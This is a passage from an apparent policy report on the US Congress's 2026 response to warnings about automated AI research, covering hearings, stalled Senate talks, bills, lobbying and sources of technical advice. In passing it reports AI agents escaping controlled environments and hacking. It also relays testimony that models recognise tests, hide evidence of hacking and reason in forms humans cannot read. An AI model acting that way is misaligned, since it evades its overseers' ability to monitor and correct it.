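OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to pass AI safety legislation, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. By Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, judged that they were only at the "concepts of a plan" stage. One senior Democrat on a House committee told him privately that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility.

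Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation of OpenAI that Friday. His letter asked Altman to answer 16 questions by October 1. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes Hawley calling OpenAI "reckless" for noticing its agents misbehaving and letting them continue. He also complained that OpenAI had limited what outside auditors could investigate. His letter therefore drew heavily on the investigation published in August, but it also cited that week's warnings from Anthropic researchers.

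On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Congress returned from recess two days later. Chuck Schumer, now the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier AI, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure (The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). He did not list automated research, though it could come up under testing. Most of the letters that followed Coxon's warning about self-improving AI were about hacking.

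Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Some senators had already heard from Kaplan and Bengio at the 2023 forum on AI risks, but they had not seen a researcher quit over those risks in front of an audience of more than 100 million.

### The Senate talks

The most likely route to a law was through three senators: Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. People familiar with the talks attributed them largely to Coxon's resignation.

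A Senate aide and a lobbyist described the draft to Reuters for *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing whether to give federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model's release, and whether to bar states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

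Most of these powers concern finished models. A lab that used a model only for its own research might never trigger a dispute over release, although "reasonable steps" could be broad enough to cover internal deployment. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups called for mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", and for no federal override of strong state laws.

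No bill appeared the following week. On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said the parties still had not agreed, so the committee could not vote on a bill until the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. The senators do not appear to have published any text since. By November 20 Cruz was talking about finding common ground in the next Congress.

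Two senators tried to pass other bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. On September 16 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for a vote on his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models. He said humans might lose control through recursive self-improvement, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass an AI risk management bill, and Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

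### The case against acting quickly

President Trump argued that the country must not lose a technological race with China. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also said that existing law gave the government enough power over AI companies, which suggested that he might veto a new bill.

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the United States lose the race to China. He also thought Congress knew less about the technology than the people building it. He wanted members to meet the companies' chief executives and hoped that any guardrails would be "voluntary", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. On September 29, Johnson and Trump met several of the executives, who signed safety commitments that included internal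 and external audits. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Blumenthal objected that a company could simply stop being morally bound.

The bills give some support to Johnson's warning about haste. Paul feared that Kennedy's kill switch might extend to software that checks drug prescriptions, a problem that hearings and a careful definition can fix. The point about expertise is weaker, because if legislators know less than the labs, they have a reason to ask the labs for reports, and writing reports would hardly slow research.

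Competition with China is a stronger objection to a pause than to monitoring. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at the September 30 hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate freely. His reasoning is plausible for agents operating in public, but less so for research inside a Chinese lab, which the government might well want to speed up.

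### Suspicions of coordination

Cruz and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and support liberal causes. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter by Amuse on X that takes Sacks's side, sets out the case for coordination. The Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so somebody must have briefed the newspaper. The first three people to share the post with a comment did so within 15 minutes, and all work on AI risk: Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has supported both Encode AI and the AI Futures Project. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

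Coxon said leaving was his own decision. When a Fox News host asked him on September 9 whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, he replied, "Not at all." Two weeks later, the publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm whose clients include well-known AI-risk figures had been trying to book an interview for him on September 9. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the firm was working with him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR*.

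Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread it (RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026)). The firm's email dates from the day after the post, so it does not contradict this account. If Pirate Wires is right, his answer on Fox was misleading.

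So Coxon probably had help with publicity. That does not make the warning false, and Pirate Wires did not claim that it was. Publicity alone also does not easily explain the response. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake grassroots campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. The industry organises campaigns too. Marketing agencies working for a group linked to its main political fund have offered influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat.

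The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account in a student paper, makes a similar charge about Pacing the Frontier, which had organisational support from Encode AI and another nonprofit. Legislators should count sources carefully, because five groups that repeat a warning on the same day may share funders and friends, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

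### The hearing of September 30

Hawley held his hearing in the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members in the preceding weeks. The hearing came a day before OpenAI's answers to Hawley's letter were due.

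Kokotajlo gave the fullest account of automated AI research. He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In the oral statement he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating their own research. He said AI already writes almost all of their code and they have begun training it to do the rest. He guessed they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028, which is close to Jack Clark's estimate of 60% for an AI system able to build its own successor.

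Kokotajlo compared today's researchers to managers with AI employees. After full automation, he said, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on AI-written explanations of what was happening. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Kokotajlo also expected it to become harder to notice when AI systems pursue the wrong goals. They increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

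Kokotajlo recommended far more transparency, and complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. He also recommended that the labs move computing power away from automating research. By his figures, each uses about half of its computing power for AI R&D. Cutting that to 10% would leave researchers with a fifth of what they have now and free 40% of the total for customers and safety work. Research might slow nearly fivefold if experiments are the main limit on progress, but it would slow by less if more AI labour can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates leave both possibilities open.

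Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said labs could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

The senators were more interested in liability, China and incident reporting. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and wanted to discuss who pays when an agent causes damage. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, were planning a bill to impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack. Ernst and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, stressed the threat from China. Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, asked about transparency and incident reporting. Andy Kim of New Jersey,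 the senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public.

Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems reason in a form that humans cannot interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning that researchers had already seen such reasoning the year before (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

This discussion was more substantial than the one in June 2025, when Moran had to raise the subject himself. But liability, Hawley's preferred remedy, mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed, so it would give Congress little early information about research that stays inside a lab. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

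### Bills to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI

Sanders formally introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House text defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and restrict systems that could help create them.

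The bill would also pause work on any model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, companies could not train or modify these models, or deploy unreleased ones. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Several current AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

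The pause would stop most automated AI research at the frontier, but dealing with automated research this way would also mean giving up most other work on frontier models. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

At the end of September Khanna proposed a narrower measure, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. A new agency would place independent auditors in every frontier lab, and developers who disabled safeguards or logs could face criminal penalties. In November Casar also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, the magazine *Reason* reported.

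A narrow ban depends heavily on its definition. Khanna described AI that improves itself and changes its objectives "without human input". If a court read this literally, a lab might escape the ban by having someone approve each step, even if that person no longer understood the research. But if "recursive self-improvement" covered any AI help with building AI, Anthropic would have broken the law when Claude wrote 80% of its merged code.

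The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act avoids this problem because it covers only measurement. Federal evaluators could ask labs how much development work AI does without human review, and how they arrived at that figure. But according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, Harrigan's office stressed that participation would remain voluntary, so a lab with something to hide could decline.

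### The election and the select committee proposals

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3 and will take control, with the power to issue subpoenas, on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' plans for investigations. Its entries from November 22 and 23 are all about the chip maker Nvidia and export controls, so automated research will have to compete for time even among members who want to investigate the industry. Trump remains president and could veto a bill.

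Many Democrats want a select committee because so many permanent committees share responsibility for AI. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked for one in the Senate on September 24. He argued that task forces and working groups had helped members learn but could not build lasting expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The committee he proposed would hold hearings and recommend policy alongside the existing committees. In the House, Lieu and Foster wanted a committee with subpoena power. Jeffries was reportedly open to the idea but had not decided by mid-September.

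After the election, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, pressed both candidates for Senate majority leader to set up a select committee on AI, and withheld his endorsement in the meantime. Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the post, supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders did not commit. Cruz thought taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

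The argument that deals most directly with automated research comes from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the possible threat from automated AI R&D is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, and that a joint select committee, with members from both chambers, is the best way to do it. Senators and representatives could question the same witnesses together and develop a shared understanding before writing separate bills.

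A select committee would at least keep AI from being assigned to the subcommittee that handles the census, but other members might learn less about AI as a result. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee because its staff could "do that work for me". Lack of expertise was also not the only obstacle in September, when the Klobuchar talks stalled because the parties had not reached an agreement. The Senate's 2023 working group also worked across committees, and three years later Hickenlooper admitted that people think Congress has done nothing.

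### How long Congress took

Congress looks quick when measured by two intervals. Pacing the Frontier was published on July 28, and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act was announced 32 days later, on August 29. Coxon's post appeared on September 8, and the hearing took place 22 days later, on September 30.

Both intervals start with a public warning, but companies had already been talking about automated research for years. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would do safety research. On October 28, 2025, it set target dates for its AI research intern and automated researcher. The table shows the number of days from these and other starting points. "Attention" means an early, datable public response by a member of Congress. The last column runs to December 4, 2026.

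| Starting point | Days to attention | Days to a bill | Days without a federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, July 5, 2023 | 721 (Moran's question) | 1,151 | 1,248 |
| Moran's question, June 25, 2025 | 0 | 430 | 527 |
| OpenAI's target dates, October 28, 2025 | 197 (Banks's letter) | 305 | 402 |
| Disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, July 21, 2026 | 2 (Lieu's kill switch bill) | 39 | 136 |
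| Pacing the Frontier, July 28, 2026 | 7 (Gottheimer's endorsement) | 32 | 129 |
| Coxon's post, September 8, 2026 | 1 (letters and proposals) | 15 | 87 |

The bill in the third column is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in every row except the last, which uses the superintelligence ban. Sanders announced the ban five days before Coxon's post and introduced it 15 days after the post, so a strict count would leave that cell empty.

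Congress took between about two weeks and more than three years to produce a bill, depending on the starting point used. The later starting points show how fast members react to news. To estimate how long a technical forecast takes to reach legislation, the earlier ones are better, though they can exaggerate the delay because in 2023 few people had reason to treat OpenAI's plan as urgent and there was little for a bill to measure.

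The length of the delay also depends on the end point chosen. The White House commitments came 21 days after Coxon's post, but they are voluntary. There is still no law, so the figures in the last column are minimums. They are already long by the standards of AI research. The 527 days since Moran's question are slightly longer than the whole 17-month intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' example.

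Quick attention from Congress has failed to produce a law before. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Schumer held the first of his briefings on June 13, and a week later Lieu and others introduced a bill for a national AI commission (Roll Call's *Congress, White House race to get arms around AI systems* (2023)), but Congress never created it.

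### Other explanations for the response

Much of what members of Congress did in September was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about it, the hearing was about it, and Casar, Sanders and Gottheimer had acted on it before Coxon resigned. Early in the month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Hawley might well have opened his investigation without the resignation, since the outside report on the break-in had come out only two weeks earlier.

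Many members probably spoke up on September 9 because the resignation made them feel they had to address in public a concern that some of them already had. The break-in does not explain why so many did. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Nate Soares of MIRI said a meeting that week with one representative grew until about six had come through, asking questions such as how much time was left.

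Earlier warnings had prepared some members of Congress. Mowshowitz reports that reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, convinced Casar of the danger. Lieu had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Members like these had proposals ready when the news came, which also helps explain how bills could appear within days of an event.

The election gave members a reason to announce plans, and possible presidential candidates hurried out their own proposals. But it also left the House with only four working days before the vote, and many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 rather than what Congress could pass in September. Interest did not collapse after November 3, which suggests that campaigning was not the whole explanation, though Hickenlooper's letters were also part of a leadership contest. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set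 their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still predicted a hard fight for Democrats, who might get some help from sceptical Republicans but faced a president opposed to anything that might hinder the industry.

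## Where legislators get technical advice

In September, members of Congress asked the president of a nonprofit how much time was left. Until 1995, they could take technical questions to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose experts worked only for Congress. No single body has replaced it, and members now rely on research agencies that cover every subject, temporary staff paid by outside groups, think tanks, and the AI companies themselves.

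### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA in 1972 because members were tired of depending on the executive branch for expertise. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees took advice on a scientific programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A committee that asks Anthropic to explain automated AI research has much the same problem.

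Over 23 years OTA produced about 750 publications, ranging from full assessments to short memoranda. A committee chair could request a study alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's governing board could also request one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Ordinary members had to go through a chair. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for most of its last decade, and the staff brought in many outside contractors. OTA's reports set out the options and their likely effects but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks many members of Congress prefer this approach to that of the National Academies, a private body that advises the government and usually looks for a consensus on what Congress should do.

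The board had three senators and three representatives from each party. The director was a nonvoting member, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, so neither party could do this alone with its six of the twelve votes.

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995, promising to shrink the government, and ended OTA's funding that year. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* recounts that the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could take over many of OTA's duties. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, admitted that OTA had done a good job but said other agencies did the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) employed auditors, not scientists, and that CRS was already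 busy.

Critics had also accused OTA of bias, especially over President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, thought the staff had just seen that the technology would not work as claimed. OTA's board was divided evenly between the parties, but that did not settle the argument, perhaps because Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's existence and Republicans had long felt that it served the Democrats.

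A more practical complaint was that OTA was slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they too often came out after Congress had made its decision. Such delays would be a serious weakness in advice on automated AI research. If OTA had begun a study in early 2025, AI would have gone from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it before the report came out.

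Some questions change more slowly, and a careful study of them could stay useful for years. Two examples are how to define "recursive self-improvement" in a law and which records would show that a lab's staff still understand their AI systems' research. Khanna's proposed ban could have benefited from a study of the definition. OTA's staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote short papers, so members did not always have to wait for the final report. A revived office could do both, with long studies of the lasting questions and a short update every few months on what AI can do.

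Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, expects a modern version to cost closer to $100 million.

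The old law forbids OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so the office could not test models itself. But it requires federal agencies to give OTA the information it asks for, which would presumably include test results from CAISI, and OTA's board could subpoena a lab that refused to answer questions.

### What Congress still has

The table compares OTA with the main sources of advice that members use now. The times are approximate, and an urgent request can move faster.

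| Source | Who asks | Who answers | How long it takes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (closed) | Committee chairs, the board, the director | Staff experts and contractors | Up to 18 months or more for a full report | Congress |
| CRS | Any member or committee | Staff analysts | Hours to months | Congress |
| GAO's technology team | Mostly committees | Scientists, engineers and analysts | Months to more than a year | Congress |
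| National Academies | Congress, usually through a law | Panels of volunteer experts | Often more than a year | Mostly the federal government |
| Fellows | The office they work in | The fellow | Often the same day | Mostly nonprofits and their donors |
| Think tanks | Aides, though many offer advice unasked | Policy staff | Hours to weeks | Donors, including some companies |
| AI companies | Members, though companies often ask for the meeting | Lobbyists, executives and researchers | Days | The company |

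GAO has come closest to taking over OTA's work. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial assessment and asked for the results by June 2002. GAO consulted 35 outside experts and published its report, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, in November 2002. It completed only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then set up a Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team with 49 staff and planned to expand it to 140. Transformer reports that the team now has more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. GAO's main job is to audit federal programmes, and it has much weaker rights to see a private lab's records than a federal agency's.

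The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is faster and easier to reach, since any member's office can ask it a question in confidence. Its analysts can explain a bill or summarise published research, but they have no special access to a lab's internal data.

These agencies and the committees have also lost staff. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee that committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, she added that in-house expertise at CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Funding for the legislative branch grew by only 8% over the last decade, and 27% of it now goes to the Capitol Police and building renovation. Noveck was recommending AI tools to help committees cope, so she had reason to stress the shortage. Her figures also cover all kinds of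 expertise. The number of staff who could judge a claim about automated AI research may have risen since 1980, when there were few such claims, but it is surely small.

Aides notice the shortage of technical advice. Samuel Hammond, FAI's director of AI policy, told Transformer that aides come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

Congress could hire more experts if it chose to. Kosar points out that its whole budget is tiny next to federal spending, but that voters often think it already has too many staff. A select committee on AI could employ some of these experts. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against such a committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1,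 has not said whether he supports creating one.

### Fellows, boot camps and volunteers

TechCongress, a nonprofit founded by a former House aide, pays technologists to work in Congress for a year, so some offices get an expert without paying for one. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that it has placed 140 technologists and that two-thirds went on to public service or nonprofit work. Fellows do not always work on what they know best. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection in 2019, but went to the Speaker's office, where she worked on rural broadband and helped write an antitrust report. She also had to spend part of the one-year post learning how Congress works.

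The Horizon Fellowship focuses on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years and has more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). FAI instead trains people who already work in government. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is for mid-career staff, and it co-sponsors a programme for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Hammond considers technical talent especially scarce on the right. Existing aides may stay in their jobs after the training ends, though they will know less than someone who has built AI systems.

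Stanford University's AI institute runs a three-day boot camp on AI for congressional aides. *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists 15 sessions for August 2026, on subjects such as chips, health care, energy and national security. None of the session titles mentions automated AI research, although the boot camp began 20 days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. The organisers had probably settled the agenda by then. Automated research may have come up anyway, since the last session was about AI agents and one of the speakers on chips, Azalia Mirhoseini, used to work at Anthropic and studies self-improving models. Most of the teachers were academics, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke at dinner on the second night.

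Experts can also help with a single hearing. Noveck described a scheme in which the Federation of American Scientists recruited more than 600 volunteers to suggest questions and information to committees. The volunteers contributed to more than 40 hearings, on subjects from clean energy to Facebook's digital currency. The scheme costs Congress almost nothing, and members still decide what to ask. It would suit hearings on automated AI research quite well, because a committee can question a witness from a lab more easily if an outside researcher has told it which figures the lab has not published.

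### Company briefings and lobbying

AI companies explain the technology to members who ask and to many who haven't asked. Transformer argues that these briefings fill the gap left by independent advice and inevitably favour the companies. The meetings can appear friendly. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, met Obernolte, who had co-written the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte said Lehane "was actually asking how he could be helpful", according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Members who want a company to invest in their district may also question it less rigorously. At the House roundtable in April, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised one panelist's company for automating its factories and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to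 talk about AI* (2026).

Lobbying reports show that this contact has grown quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $9.4 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $6 million in all of 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, they spent $1.53 million and $2.11 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

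Larger technology companies spend more. Meta's first-quarter figure in the table comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and its third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | Earlier in 2026 | July to September 2026 |
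|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million (first quarter) | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million (second quarter) | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million (second quarter) | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million (second quarter) | $1.53 million |

Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter, and Google spent $2.9 million. Apple spent a record $3.1 million in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Companies may use different accounting rules, so comparisons between them are approximate. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the third-quarter total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, compared with $5.8 million in the table. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's method.

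Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about six for every ten members of Congress, according to the reform group Issue One (2026). Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, which is more than the last annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but less than that budget adjusted for inflation.

These totals cover far more than AI research. In the third quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists dealt with children's online safety, chip exports and electricity prices, among other subjects. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed security tests for its best models, systems for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Automated AI research is not on Infobae's list of their topics, but it could easily come up under safety oversight. The reports also include little detail about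 what a lobbyist told a member, so readers may not be able to tell whether an engineer explained how agents run experiments or a lobbyist argued against a bill.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic has asked lawmakers to make AI safety laws cover more models. The report also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complaining that "all of the money" is against regulation, which is too strong. But companies that want regulation also want rules that are acceptable to them.

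### Who pays the advisers

Donors attract similar suspicion. Some with strong views on AI are accused of paying for supposedly neutral advisers in the offices that write AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the organisation behind the Horizon Fellowship started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it consider AI a grave danger.

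Public records only partly show who funds the Horizon Institute. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Another $17.4 million came through three organisations that mostly pass on other people's money: National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who originally gave more than half of the listed money.

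Funders had a chance to influence the choice of fellows, but the funding doesn't show what the fellows told their bosses, who can ignore them. Transformer mentions critics who think such fellowships are too close to the technology industry, nearly the opposite of the Examiner's complaint. Both complaints could be right about different fellows. Publishing each fellow's funders and recent employers would let members judge for themselves.

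Campaign money raises a harder problem because it goes to the members themselves. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that the five members of the House Democrats' commission on AI received outsized support from AI investors, executives and political funds. One of those funds, Leading the Future, endorsed Gottheimer, a co-chair of the commission, and spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. The Stanford Review reports that Anthropic is the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign committee and the second largest to Lieu's. Gottheimer has still called for mandatory rules and Lieu introduced the kill switch bill, so the money did not keep them from proposing regulation, though it may have affected what kind.

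The usual reply is that companies and donors employ or fund most of the people who understand the subject. Congress cannot match the pay at Google or OpenAI. This argument is even stronger for automated AI research, because Kokotajlo learned about it partly by working at OpenAI, and METR could study it at Anthropic only by invitation. Legislators would learn very little if they refused to hear anyone with such ties.

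But the reply works better for facts than for judgement. At the 2025 hearing, Jack Clark could speak with authority about how Claude had behaved in an experiment, but he was not a neutral judge of whether outside checks on labs should be mandatory. Members need someone who can tell these two kinds of answer apart. Kosar calls this person a broker, who can help legislators see "what they're not being told". He accepts that Congress would not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but thinks it could hire some who know far more than the average member. This seems right, because checking a lab's claims takes less skill than building its models. Even a few people who could do it would make company briefings more useful.

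### How California got from a veto to a law

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep a way to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous.

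The same day, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop better rules. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led a working group that published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released its final report on June 17.

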